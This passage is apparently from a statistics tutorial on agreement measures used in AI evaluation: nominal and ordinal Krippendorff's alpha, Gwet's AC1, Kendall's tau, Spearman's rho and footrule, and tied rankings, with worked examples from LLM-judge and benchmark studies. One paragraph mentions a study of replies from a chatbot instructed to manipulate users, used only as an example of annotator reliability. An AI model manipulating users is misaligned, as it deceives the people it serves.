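| Low and high; high and low | 0.71 | 0.37 |

In the second case, the mismatches are 2.2 times as large as chance mismatches, so ordinal alpha falls far below nominal alpha. This could happen when annotators rate sarcastic answers, which are harmless as jokes but very harmful if taken literally, or when one annotator sometimes reads the scale backwards. An ordinal alpha below the nominal one is a good reason to look at the disputed items.

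The two coefficients are equal when annotators use only two categories, even if the scale has more, as when every rating on a five-point scale is a 4 or a 5.

*Rating Roulette*, however, says in its appendix that the ordinal distance often gives a larger observed disagreement than the nominal distance, "hence smaller α". This doesn't follow, because expected disagreement, which the paper calculates with the same distance function, also gets larger. In the newspaper data, switching from nominal to ordinal distances raises observed disagreement from 0.37 to 927, but expected disagreement rises proportionally more, from 0.71 to 3,858, so alpha goes up.

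The opposite also occurs in real ratings by LLM judges. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges of Unstructured Textual Data* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) used a Claude model to condense more than 13,000 survey comments into 70 summaries of their main themes. People and five LLM judges then rated how well each theme's name, description and sample quotation fitted together, from 1 (not aligned) to 3 (completely aligned). Here is how each judge compared with the human ratings.

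| Judge | Matching ratings | Nominal alpha | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 79% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Titan Express | 78% | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 | 79% | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 76% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Nova Pro | 76% | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Ordinal alpha is higher in every row and in all ten pairwise comparisons between LLM judges. One would expect this when annotators broadly share an understanding of a scale but differ over borderline cases.

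The choice of coefficient also affects how the judges rank. Titan Express is second of the five on nominal alpha but last on ordinal alpha. It matched the human ratings about as often as Claude 2.1 did, but its mismatches were larger. By the formula above, they were 86 per cent of the size expected by chance, compared with 69 per cent for Claude 2.1. Sonnet 3.5 would rank first on Cohen's kappa, at 0.44, although its nominal alpha is tied for the lowest. This gap suggests that Sonnet 3.5 and the human raters used the three categories at different rates, which kappa penalizes less than alpha does.

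### Choosing between nominal and ordinal alpha

Under Hayes and Krippendorff's rule, a coefficient should use all the information in the scale, with information "neither spuriously added nor ignored". Using nominal alpha on ordered categories ignores their order, while using ordinal alpha on unordered categories adds an order they don't have.

The second mistake can change alpha substantially. In the same ten answers, with the two disputes between 1 and 3, the numbers could instead stand for types of violation: 1 for disinformation, 2 for illegal activity and 3 for unethical behaviour. Ordinal alpha is 0.37. If the analyst had listed illegal activity last, the disputed types would be neighbours and ordinal alpha would be 0.88. Nominal alpha is 0.71 in both cases, as it should be, because the order of the list is arbitrary.

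Codes such as "not applicable" or "cannot judge" cause the same problem on an otherwise ordered scale. If a harm scale runs from 1 to 5 and 6 means "cannot judge", the software will place 6 just above "extremely harmful". A disagreement between "harmless" and "cannot judge" then counts as the worst possible. Treating the code as a missing rating corrects the distances but hides any disagreement about which answers can be judged. It is better to report nominal alpha for whether an answer can be judged and ordinal alpha for the ratings of those that can.

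A scale that mixes two dimensions is harder to spot. The categories "refuses", "answers vaguely", "answers fully but harmlessly" and "answers harmfully" look ordered, but the first three describe how much the chatbot complied and the last describes harm. Annotators who agree that an answer is both vague and harmful could still choose different categories, and the distance between those categories would have no clear meaning. Using two separate scales would avoid this.

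The preference labels in *Rating Roulette* are borderline between ordinal and nominal. Placing "tie" between the other two labels is reasonable if it means the two answers are about equally good. However, the LLM judges were told to choose "tie" if they could not pick a clear favourite, so "tie" might also cover pairs they were unable to assess.

Even when the categories have a real order, ordinal alpha can be the wrong measure for a particular use. Suppose a researcher only wants to know which newspaper articles portray the challenger as a likely winner. Reducing the ratings to "3" and "less than 3" gives an alpha of 0.43, far below the ordinal value of 0.76. Splitting the scale between 1 and 2 gives 0.63, and splitting it between 0 and 1 gives 0.69. Ordinal alpha gives little weight to near misses, but a near miss that crosses the cut-off is a full disagreement for someone who uses only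 the cut-off. An evaluator who plans to block every answer rated 4 or higher should therefore also compute alpha on "block" and "don't block".

### Why a higher alpha does not show that a distance function is better

Choosing the distance function that gives the highest alpha is a mistake, because a higher alpha doesn't mean that the function fits the annotators' judgments better. In the newspaper data, if the size of a mismatch is the number of steps raised to some power, alpha for the same annotations rises with the power.

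| Power | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 0 (nominal) | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 (interval) | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.92 |

Alpha rises with the power even though the ratings stay the same, because higher powers give more weight to large mismatches, which are common among random pairs of ratings but rare among ratings of the same article. Since no article received both a 0 and a 3, an analyst could bring alpha as close to 1 as they liked by increasing the power.

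In *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) found the same problem with more complicated annotations, which have many possible distance functions. For translations of the same sentences, alpha was 0.28 with Levenshtein distance, which counts the edits needed to turn one text into another, and 0.17 with GLEU, which is designed for comparing translated sentences. For boxes drawn around objects in images, alpha was 0.69 with ordinary geometric distance and 0.51 with generalised intersection over union, which measures how well the boxes overlap. Specialists consider the second function better in both cases.

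One problem is that alpha compares only two averages. Braylan and colleagues describe two hypothetical datasets that both have an alpha of 0.33. In one, distances between annotations of the same item overlap heavily with distances between annotations of different items, and in the other they hardly overlap. A good distance function should separate same-item pairs from different-item pairs, so they propose comparing the full distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

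This method ranked the distance functions for translations and boxes in the order specialists would expect. It did less well on diagrams of sentence structure, where alpha gave the highest rank to the function that earlier work had found best, but this method ranked a different one first. Braylan and colleagues also warn that the two distributions overlap more when there are few possible answers, so the method is unlikely to help much with a five-point scale. For such a scale, the distance function has to be based on what the categories mean and how bad each kind of confusion would be.

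### Low alpha when annotators nearly always match

For yes-or-no labels, the choice of distance function does not affect alpha, but a rare label can still make alpha very low even when nearly all labels match. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Command-A's refusal labels matched 99.89 per cent of the time, but their alpha was 0.00. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels for the same question matched 99.88 per cent of the time, and their alpha was 0.86. Each judge labelled 1,800 answers, 300 in each of six languages.

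A very small difference in the labels could produce this gap. If Command-A labelled one answer a refusal in one language and never used the label again, its match rate would be 99.89 per cent and its alpha would be zero ("no reliability"). The lone refusal label mismatches every other label for the same answer, but it would also mismatch any other label drawn at random, so observed and expected disagreement are equal. If the data included one more answer, which the judge labelled a refusal in all six languages, the match rate would stay the same but alpha would rise to 0.86 ("good reliability").

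*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* provides a wider range of cases. Three doctoral students each labelled 100 texts from 14 political science studies, deciding whether each text contained a particular concept. The table shows six of the studies. The last column is the expected disagreement, which equals (1 − match rate) / (1 − alpha). With two labels, expected disagreement is about 0.5 when the labels are equally common and approaches 0 as one becomes rare.

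| Concept | Matching labels | Alpha | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 98.7% | 0.869 | 0.10 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.372 | 0.16 |
| Western dysfunction | 88.7% | 0.392 | 0.19 |
| Fiscal policy | 88.0% | 0.734 | 0.45 |
| Adversary's domestic politics | 64.0% | 0.266 | 0.49 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53.3% | −0.022 | 0.46 |

The students' labels matched about equally often on Western dysfunction and fiscal policy, but alpha is nearly twice as high for fiscal policy because both labels were common on that topic.

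Rare labels do not always make alpha low, though. Only about one label in 20 was positive for negative campaigning, the most lopsided split of the six concepts, yet its alpha is the highest. The figures imply that the students split on two texts and unanimously found negative campaigning in about four others, whereas for commercial issues they split on 15 texts and unanimously found the concept in at most three. So the low alpha for commercial issues does show that when one student found the concept, the others often did not. The high alpha for negative campaigning is fragile, however, because changing one label on one more text would lower it from 0.87 to about 0.8.

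Expected disagreement is close to its maximum in the last two rows, so their low alphas reflect real disagreement among the students rather than rare labels. For the adversary's domestic politics, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The researchers also had 13 LLMs label the same texts, and the models disagreed with one another much more on texts the students had disagreed on. This suggests that many of the disagreements came from ambiguous texts or instructions rather than carelessness.

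Expected disagreement can also help check whether skewed labels explain a low alpha. In *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025), three annotators ranked versions of a chatbot's reply by how manipulative they were. Alpha was 0.23, although 77 per cent of ratings ranked the reply from a model told to manipulate as more manipulative than its ordinary reply. The paper attributes the low alpha partly to real ambiguity and partly to this skew. But with a split of 77 to 23, expected disagreement on that comparison would be 0.35, not far below the maximum of 0.5, so ambiguity probably explains more of the low alpha than skew does. The paper's other defence, that it relies only on the overall direction of the ratings, is stronger, because annotators can show that one group of replies is more manipulative on average without agreeing about each reply.

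### Gwet's objection and Krippendorff's reply

Many statisticians see it as a defect in a coefficient if it is low when annotators agree on nearly every item. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) notes that complaints about such "paradoxes" in kappa and alpha have multiplied since 2013. Gwet (2015) argues in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* that the problem is how these coefficients estimate chance agreement, which is calculated as if annotators had chosen every label by chance, when at most a small portion of the labels could be guesses.

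Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as the other chance-corrected coefficients but a different estimate of chance agreement. If p is the share of labels that are "harmful", then with two labels

expected agreement in alpha = p² + (1 − p)²

expected agreement in AC1 = 2p(1 − p)

Apart from alpha's small correction for sample size, the two estimates of chance agreement add up to 1, so one rises as the other falls. Both are 0.5 when the two labels are equally common. When 5 per cent of labels are "harmful", alpha's estimate is 0.905 and AC1's is 0.095. AC2 extends AC1 with weights for ordered categories.

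On the newspaper data, where no category dominates, AC1 is 0.51 and nominal alpha is 0.48. When both coefficients use the squared distances of interval alpha, Gwet's is 0.85 and Krippendorff's is 0.76, so the choice between them can matter for graded ratings even without a dominant category.

The argument for AC1 is that annotators may know that most answers are harmless. If two people carefully read 400 answers and agree that 361 are harmless, it seems odd to attribute almost all of that agreement to chance.

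Krippendorff argues that data without variation cannot demonstrate reliability. In his account, alpha is zero when annotators cannot distinguish among the items, and labels that hardly vary give no evidence that they can. Annotators who labeled everything harmless without reading it would produce the same data as annotators who read every item and found it harmless. Krippendorff therefore recommends checking how much information the data contain about reliability, much as a researcher would check whether an experiment had enough statistical power.

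*Do not force agreement* (2016) objects that this definition arbitrarily changes the meaning of reliability. It says that Krippendorff once treated reliability and agreement between annotators as synonyms, and that many scholars still take reliability coefficients to indicate agreement.

In the earlier example, two annotators each pick 20 of 400 answers at random and call them harmful. Their labels match 90.5 per cent of the time, and alpha is about 0 while AC1 is 0.90. An evaluator who relied on AC1 would accept these labels, even though they are useless for finding harmful answers. This seems a decisive reason not to use AC1 alone when the rare label is the important one, as it usually is in safety work.

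Gwet's argument still has merit, because a low alpha on skewed data is not a fair measure of the annotators. Suppose two annotators each catch 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Their agreement scores will depend on what share of the answers is harmful.

| | 2% of answers harmful | 50% of answers harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Matching labels | 95.8% | 89.0% |
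| Alpha | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| AC1 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The annotators are equally skilled in both columns, but their labels are less useful when only 2 per cent of answers are harmful. Harmless answers are then so common that mistakes on them make up just over half of what each annotator flags. An alpha of 0.42 is a reasonable warning about those labels, whereas AC1 is 0.95 despite the errors.

Adding harmful answers to the sample is a good way to test whether annotators can recognise them. But the resulting alpha of 0.78 applies to data with that mix of answers, so an evaluator should not quote it as the reliability of labels on ordinary traffic, where harmful answers are rare.

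## Spearman's footrule, Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Spearman's footrule, Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho all compare two rankings of the same n items, here AI models. This section assumes that both rankings are complete and have no ties. The next section covers ties, missing models and mistakes at the top of a ranking.

If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the three measures start from these distances:

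footrule = sum over models of |d|

Kendall distance = number of pairs of models that the two rankings put in opposite orders

sum of squares = sum over models of d²

The footrule counts places moved, the Kendall distance counts reversed (discordant) pairs, and the sum of squares adds the squares of the places moved, which gives long moves extra weight. A model that moves four places adds 4 to the footrule and 16 to the sum of squares. All three distances are 0 when the rankings are identical.

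Tau and rho turn the last two distances into coefficients that run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones:

tau = 1 − 4 × Kendall distance / (n(n − 1))

rho = 1 − 6 × sum of squares / (n(n² − 1))

"Kendall's tau" can refer to either a correlation coefficient or a distance. In *A Weighted Generalization of the Graham-Diaconis Inequality for Ranked List Similarity*, Dasdan (2018) uses it for the distance, so 0 means identical rankings and, after normalisation, 1 means opposite ones. A value of 0.1 therefore means excellent agreement if it is the normalised distance, but almost none if it is the correlation coefficient.

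The footrule between two complete rankings without ties is always even. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2021), in *An Experimental (yet fully rigorous!) Study of a certain "Measure Of Disarray"*, tell how the mathematician Noga Alon proved this at the age of twelve, after guests at a Eurovision party had used the footrule to score their guesses of the final ranking. The signed rank differences add up to 0, because both rankings use the same ranks. Making a negative difference positive adds twice its size, so changing −3 to 3 adds 6, and the total stays even. An odd footrule between two complete rankings therefore indicates an arithmetic mistake or a tie.

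### Maximum values and random rankings

A raw distance is hard to interpret without its maximum possible value and its average for random rankings. The averages below assume that every order is equally likely.

| | Maximum | Random average | Maximum and average for 5 models | Maximum and average for 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footrule | n²/2, rounded down | (n² − 1)/3 | 12 and 8 | 50 and 33 |
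| Kendall distance | n(n − 1)/2 | n(n − 1)/4 | 10 and 5 | 45 and 22.5 |
| Sum of squares | n(n² − 1)/3 | n(n² − 1)/6 | 40 and 20 | 330 and 165 |

Dividing a distance by its maximum normalises it to between 0 and 1. For the Kendall distance and the sum of squares, the average over random rankings is half the maximum. Reversing one of the two rankings makes every discordant pair concordant and vice versa, so a Kendall distance of d becomes the maximum minus d. The same holds for the sum of squares. Tau and rho therefore average 0 for random rankings.

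The footrule lacks this symmetry, and its average over random orders is about two thirds of its maximum. For ten models, the average normalised footrule is 33/50, or 0.66. Dasdan computed the same figure from all 3,628,800 orders of ten items, and 0.50 for the normalised Kendall distance. A normalised footrule of 0.5 is therefore better than chance, though readers used to other measures might mistake it for chance level.

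This also affects attempts to put the footrule on a scale from −1 to 1. Dasdan suggests computing 1 − 2v, where v is the normalised distance. For the Kendall distance this is simply tau. But for the footrule it gives random rankings of ten models an average of −0.32, which looks like disagreement. To make the random average 0, an evaluator can use

rescaled footrule = 1 − 3 × footrule / (n² − 1)

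This equals 1 for identical rankings, but its minimum is only about −0.5.

Two rankings can also have a normalised footrule of 1 without being exact reversals of each other. *The depth of a permutation (2012)*, which studies half the footrule, counts the orders that reach the maximum. With an even number of models, these are all the orders that swap the top and bottom halves, whatever the order within each half. Ten models have 14,400 such orders. One of them moves the bottom five models above the top five and keeps the order within each half. Its normalised footrule is 1, but 20 of the 45 pairs are still in their original order and tau is −0.11. Tau and rho equal −1 only for the full reversal.

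### Two rankings with the same footrule

Suppose experts rank five models from P, the best, to T, the worst, and two LLM judges rank the same models.

| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge A | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Judge B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Judge A puts the experts' third and fourth models above their first and second. Judge B swaps the best model with the worst and leaves the other three in place. Four models move two places each in A's ranking, and two models move four places each in B's. The footrule is therefore 8 for both judges, although their values of Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho differ.

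| | Footrule | Discordant pairs | Sum of squares | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 4 | 16 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Judge B | 8 | 7 | 32 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

A footrule of 8 is exactly the random average for five models, so on that measure both judges did as well as someone ordering the models at random. By tau and rho, A did slightly better than that and B did worse. (With five models, chance alone moves tau a long way: its standard deviation over random rankings is 0.41. The point of the example is how the measures work, since neither tau would be good evidence about a real judge.)

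The footrule and the Kendall distance differ because the footrule counts only each model's net change in rank, which is the number of models that overtake it minus the number it overtakes. In A's ranking, R and S both overtake P and Q. No model both overtakes and is overtaken, so each of the four discordant pairs moves one model down a place and the other up a place, for a total of 8 places.

In B's ranking, Q moves above P but T moves above Q, so Q stays second. R and S keep their places for the same reason. B reverses seven pairs, which would add up to 14 places if no moves cancelled, but six of those places cancel, so the footrule is 8. Q adds nothing to the footrule, even though B reverses the experts' preferences for P over Q and for Q over T.

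Rho separates the judges even more sharply than tau does because it gives more weight to reversing two models that the experts placed far apart, while tau counts every reversed pair equally. The sum of squares is twice the sum of the gaps in the discordant pairs, where a gap is the number of places by which the two models differ in the experts' ranking. A's discordant pairs are P–R, P–S, Q–R and Q–S, with gaps of 2, 3, 1 and 2. These add up to 8, so A's sum of squares is 16. B's seven discordant pairs include P–T, with a gap of 4, and their gaps add up to 16, so B's sum of squares is 32.

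The right measure depends on how the evaluator will use the ranking. Tau suits someone who uses a judge to decide which of two models is better, because it directly shows how often the judge orders pairs correctly. Rho is preferable if confusing a very good model with a very bad one is much worse than confusing neighbours. The footrule is the easiest to explain, since dividing it by n gives the average number of places that a model moved, here 1.6 for both judges. But it doesn't show whether many models moved a little or a few moved a lot. Despite the equal averages, someone who deployed each judge's top-ranked model would get the experts' third choice from A and their last choice from B.

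### The Diaconis–Graham inequality

There are limits to how far the footrule and the Kendall distance can diverge. Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that for any two complete rankings

Kendall distance + least number of exchanges ≤ footrule ≤ 2 × Kendall distance

An exchange swaps any two models, however far apart they are, and the middle term counts how few exchanges would turn one ranking into the other. (If only neighbouring models could trade places, the least number of swaps would be the Kendall distance itself.)

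To find the least number of exchanges, we start with any model, see whose place it has taken, then see whose place that model has taken, and continue until we return to the start. The models visited form a cycle, and a model that hasn't moved is a cycle by itself. Cayley showed in 1849 that this number is n minus the number of cycles (recalled in Archer, Geary and Laudone, 2024, *Pattern-avoiding shallow permutations*). In A's ranking, P and R have traded places, Q and S have traded places, and T has stayed put, so there are three cycles and two exchanges. B's ranking has four cycles and needs one exchange.

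| | Kendall distance + exchanges | Footrule | 2 × Kendall distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4 + 2 = 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Judge B | 7 + 1 = 8 | 8 | 14 |

The two judges' rankings reach different bounds. With a footrule of 8, the upper bound requires a Kendall distance of at least 4. The lower bound limits it to 7, because turning one ranking into a different one takes at least one exchange. The two judges' Kendall distances therefore differ by as much as a shared footrule of 8 allows.

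The upper bound follows from the argument about overtaking. Each discordant pair moves one model down a place and another up a place, so the total movement is twice the Kendall distance before opposite moves cancel, and cancelling can only reduce it. Nothing cancels when no model both overtakes and is overtaken. Hadjicostas and Monico, in *A re‐examination of the Diaconis‐Graham inequality on the symmetric group*, state equivalently that the footrule is exactly twice the Kendall distance if and only if no three models come out in fully reversed order. By the count they cite, 42 of the 120 possible rankings of five models meet this condition. A meets it, but B does not because it fully reverses P, Q and T, among other triples.

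The lower bound is much harder to prove. Hadjicostas and Monico describe the original proof as long and unintuitive, and give another that tracks how each measure changes when two models in the wrong order swap places. Many computer scientists use a weaker version without the exchanges, in which the footrule is between one and two times the Kendall distance.

The inequality implies that two rankings with a small footrule also have few discordant pairs, and vice versa. For example, two rankings of ten models with a footrule of 10 can have as few as 5 or as many as 9 discordant pairs, which correspond to tau values of 0.78 and 0.60.

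| Change to a ranking of ten models | Footrule | Discordant pairs | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 1st with 2nd, 3rd with 4th, and so on | 10 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Exchange two models five places apart | 10 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The guarantee is weaker for less similar rankings. When the footrule equals its average for random rankings and there are many models, tau can be anywhere from roughly −1/3 to 1/3. The inequality doesn't cover rho, which differs more than tau between the two rows of the table.

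Dasdan calls the footrule and the Kendall distance equivalent because each is within a small constant factor of the other, and takes this as a reason to use the simpler one, the footrule. This is sensible when any measure of rough similarity will do, as when a search company monitors whether its results have changed. It is less convincing when an evaluator wants to choose the better of two judges, because the measures can rank the judges differently. Suppose Judge C agrees with the experts except for exchanging P and S. C has a better footrule than A, at 6 against 8. But C has five discordant pairs to A's four, so A has the higher tau, at 0.2 against 0. A also has the higher rho, at 0.2 against 0.1.

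### How closely the measures track each other

Examples chosen to make the measures disagree exaggerate how often they do. Ekhad and Zeilberger computed that the footrule and the Kendall distance have covariance (n + 1)(n² + 1)/30 over all orderings of n items. They credit the footrule's variance, (n + 1)(2n² + 7)/45, to Diaconis and Graham. The variance of the Kendall distance is n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/72. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation between the two distances.

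| Number of models | Correlation between footrule and Kendall distance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| Limit as n grows | 3/√10, or about 0.95 |

The square of the limit is 0.9, so even with very many models, a linear fit on one distance leaves a tenth of the variance in the other unexplained. The Kendall distance and the sum of squares are more closely correlated. Their correlation is 0.98 for both five and ten models and approaches 1 as n grows.

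Dasdan's count over the orders of ten items gives a similar result. The ratio of the footrule to the Kendall distance averages 1.5, the middle of the range that the inequality allows, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The ratio is 2 for Judge A and 1.14 for Judge B, so both are unusual.

These figures are averages that assume all orders are equally likely. Two rankings of real models usually resemble each other, and their differences may be systematic. For instance, if a fault in one benchmark affects a single model, that model may move a long way while the others barely move. It takes little work to compute all three measures and, when they diverge, to look at the models responsible.

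### Tau and the share of correctly ordered pairs

Tau has a more direct interpretation than the other two measures. If two rankings order a share s of the pairs alike, they order 1 − s of them oppositely, and tau is the first share minus the second:

tau = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

A tau of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on 75 per cent of the pairs. Judge A's tau of 0.2 means that A ordered six of the ten pairs as the experts did. Two random rankings agree on half the pairs on average, which corresponds to a tau of 0.

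In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) call this share "decision accuracy", a term from earlier work by Magnusson and colleagues. They consider a developer who must choose a dataset for training a large language model but can't afford to train one on every candidate. The developer trains small models instead, compares them on a benchmark, and hopes that large models would come out in the same order. To see how often this works, they used models trained on 25 datasets, ranked the datasets separately by the small and the large models' scores, and calculated the share of the 300 pairs that both rankings ordered alike. An appendix shows that decision accuracy is a rescaled tau.

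In one experiment, they used models with 150 million parameters to predict the order of models with a billion. They compared each benchmark's usual score, such as the percentage of correct answers, with "bits per byte", which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The taus below follow from the published decision accuracies.

| Benchmark | Usual score: decision accuracy | Tau | Bits per byte: decision accuracy | Tau |
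|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 74.3% | 0.49 | 95.3% | 0.91 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3% | 0.47 | 72.7% | 0.45 |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% | 0.02 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | −0.08 | 76.7% | 0.53 |

On the two mathematics benchmarks, the small models' usual scores predicted the large models' order no better than chance. Their decision accuracies were 51 and 46 per cent, where chance would give 50 per cent with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points for 25 unrelated items. Bits per byte helped a great deal on three of the four benchmarks, probably because small models solve so few mathematics problems that the percentage solved barely separates them.

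Heineman and colleagues prefer decision accuracy to tau because it is easier to interpret, and this seems right for a developer choosing between two datasets. But readers may forget that random guessing scores 50 per cent. The same improvement also looks different on the two scales. When 60-million-parameter models were used to predict the ranking of billion-parameter ones, averaging each model's score over its last few training checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9 to 71.3 per cent. That is a gain of 2.4 points, or 0.048 in tau.

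The study also tested whether its main finding held for rho, which gives extra weight to large changes in rank. It had found that a benchmark's decision accuracy tends to be high when the models' scores are widely spread compared with how much a single model's score fluctuates late in training. This signal-to-noise ratio explained 57 per cent of the variance in decision accuracy and 49 per cent of the variance in rho, so the relationship held but was weaker.

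Decision accuracy, like tau, counts every pair equally. Reversing two datasets with almost identical results lowers it as much as reversing the best and the worst, although the first mistake would barely affect the large model's performance. An evaluator who has the scores can therefore also report the average loss in the large model's performance from choosing the wrong dataset.

### A footrule study of code models

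Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) used the footrule in *When Benchmarks Talk* to test whether the models that are best at solving a fully specified programming problem are also best at solving it in conversation. In the static setting, ten models received the full problem and had one attempt. In the interactive settings, they received only a one-sentence summary, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing a user who knew the full problem and a correct solution, gave feedback over up to five rounds. The feedback took four forms: a sentence, a paragraph, a rewritten question, or comments on specific lines of code. On each of three benchmarks, Pan and colleagues ranked the models by the share of test cases their programs passed, then computed the normalised footrule between the static ranking and each interactive one.

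The twelve distances run from 0.044 to 0.356. For feedback on code, they are 0.222 on ClassEval, 0.267 on APPS and 0.356 on LiveCodeBench. (The text gives the top of this range as 0.346, apparently a misprint.)

For comparison, the paper puts the value for uncorrelated rankings at 0.73, but the correct average for ten models is 0.66. Its appendix assumes that a model moves (n + 1)/3 places on average, or 3.67 for ten models, which is the average gap between two different ranks. But a model can also keep its rank, which happens by chance one time in ten, and including those cases lowers the average to 3.3 places. Ten models then move 33 places in total, and 33/50 is 0.66. The version Pan and colleagues published at a conference in July 2025 still gives 0.73.

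The distances have a second problem, which happens to cancel the first. By the paper's formula, the divisor for ten models is 50, so every distance should be a multiple of 0.04, because the footrule is always even. But 0.222, 0.267 and 0.356 are not. They are 10/45, 12/45 and 16/45, and 45 is the maximum of the Kendall distance for ten models, not of the footrule. Recomputing the ClassEval rankings from the published scores confirms this: the four footrules are 10, 12, 12 and 12, and dividing them by 45 gives the published distances exactly. On this scale the random average is 33/45, which is 0.73. The published distances and the published baseline are therefore comparable with each other, but neither is comparable with a footrule normalised in the usual way. (On LiveCodeBench, only one of the four distances can be recovered from the published scores, perhaps because the study averaged over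 difficulty levels in a different way.)

The ClassEval ranking with feedback on code shows how much the models actually moved.

| Model | Static rank | Rank with feedback on code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4 | 4 |
| Aya | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7 | 5 |
| Reka | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 8 |
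| Gemma-7B | 10 | 9 |

The footrule is 10, so the correctly normalised distance is 0.20. Six of the 45 pairs are discordant, which gives a tau of 0.73, and the squared rank differences sum to 16, which gives a rho of 0.90. The paper describes the static and interactive rankings as having "relatively weak positive correlation" in many settings, and concludes that the models' relative performance changes "radically". That seems too strong here, because the same four models stay in the top four and no model moves more than two places. The largest published distance, 16/45 on LiveCodeBench, is about half the random average, so the claim of a substantial change in ranking has better support there.

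None of the three measures accounts for how far apart the models' scores are. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o traded first place although their scores differed by only about one percentage point in the static setting and by less with feedback. Reka went from passing 67 per cent of test cases to passing 11 per cent, but it was already eighth of ten, so it could fall only two places.

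## Ties, incomplete rankings and mistakes at the top

The formulas for the footrule, tau and rho assume that both rankings contain the same models and have no ties. Evaluation data often violate both assumptions. Leaderboards list different models, and five-point ratings produce many ties. In the earlier example of 1,000 harm ratings, 52 per cent of all pairs of ratings are tied. The standard measures also treat all places alike, although readers usually care more about which model is first than about which is ninth.

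### Tau-a, tau-b and gamma

Suppose two annotators rate five answers for harm.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Annotator B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Seven of the ten pairs of answers are concordant, meaning that A and B put them in the same order, and none are discordant. Only A ties answers 1 and 2, only B ties answers 2 and 3, and both tie answers 4 and 5.

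The three common coefficients have the same numerator, concordant minus discordant pairs, but divide it by different things:

tau-a = 7 / (all pairs) = 7/10 = 0.70

tau-b = 7 / √(pairs A separates × pairs B separates) = 7/√(8 × 8) = 0.875

gamma = 7 / (concordant + discordant pairs) = 7/7 = 1.00

Without ties, all three equal the tau of the previous section. Kendall introduced tau-b in 1945, and Leo Goodman and William Kruskal introduced gamma in 1954.

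Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain the reasoning behind the two taus. Tau-a is the average tau that would result from breaking every tie at random. It suits a comparison with a reference ranking, where a tie in the other ranking is a failure to decide. But tied rankings can't reach a tau-a of 1, so an exact copy of A's ratings would score only 0.80 against the original. Tau-b, which suits a comparison between two annotators of equal standing, corrects for the information that ties remove, so the copy would score 1.

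Gamma leaves out every pair that either annotator ties, which can make agreement look much stronger than it is. Say experts rank five models from worst to best and an LLM judge rates them 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The judge separates only the best model from the rest, but it orders all four of those pairs correctly, so gamma is 1. Tau-b is 0.63 and tau-a is 0.40. Gamma is reasonable if a tie means "no opinion", as long as the evaluator also reports how many pairs it is based on.

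Ties create the same problem for rho. On the ratings by A and B, the ordinary correlation of average ranks is 0.917. The shortcut formula based on the sum of squared rank differences is exact only without ties, and here it gives 0.925. Averaging rho over all ways of breaking the ties gives 0.825.

The footrule depends on how the analyst numbers tied places. The footrule between A and B is 2 with average ranks and 1 with "dense" ranks, which leave no gaps after a tie. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, had three professional translators rank five versions of each of 886 passages, with ties allowed. They report converting the rankings to dense ranks and finding an average tau-b of 0.71 between translators. The conversion can't affect tau-b, which depends only on order, but it does affect the mean rank they report for each version.

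Some software breaks ties in an arbitrary but fixed way, such as alphabetically. Corsi and Urbano show that this inflates agreement between search engines' results, because tied documents appear in the same order in both lists. Listing tied models by name would inflate agreement between leaderboards in the same way.

A paper that reports only "Kendall's tau" on tied data therefore doesn't specify which coefficient it used. This omission is important because A and B score either 0.70 or 1, depending on the coefficient.

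### Tied scores in machine translation

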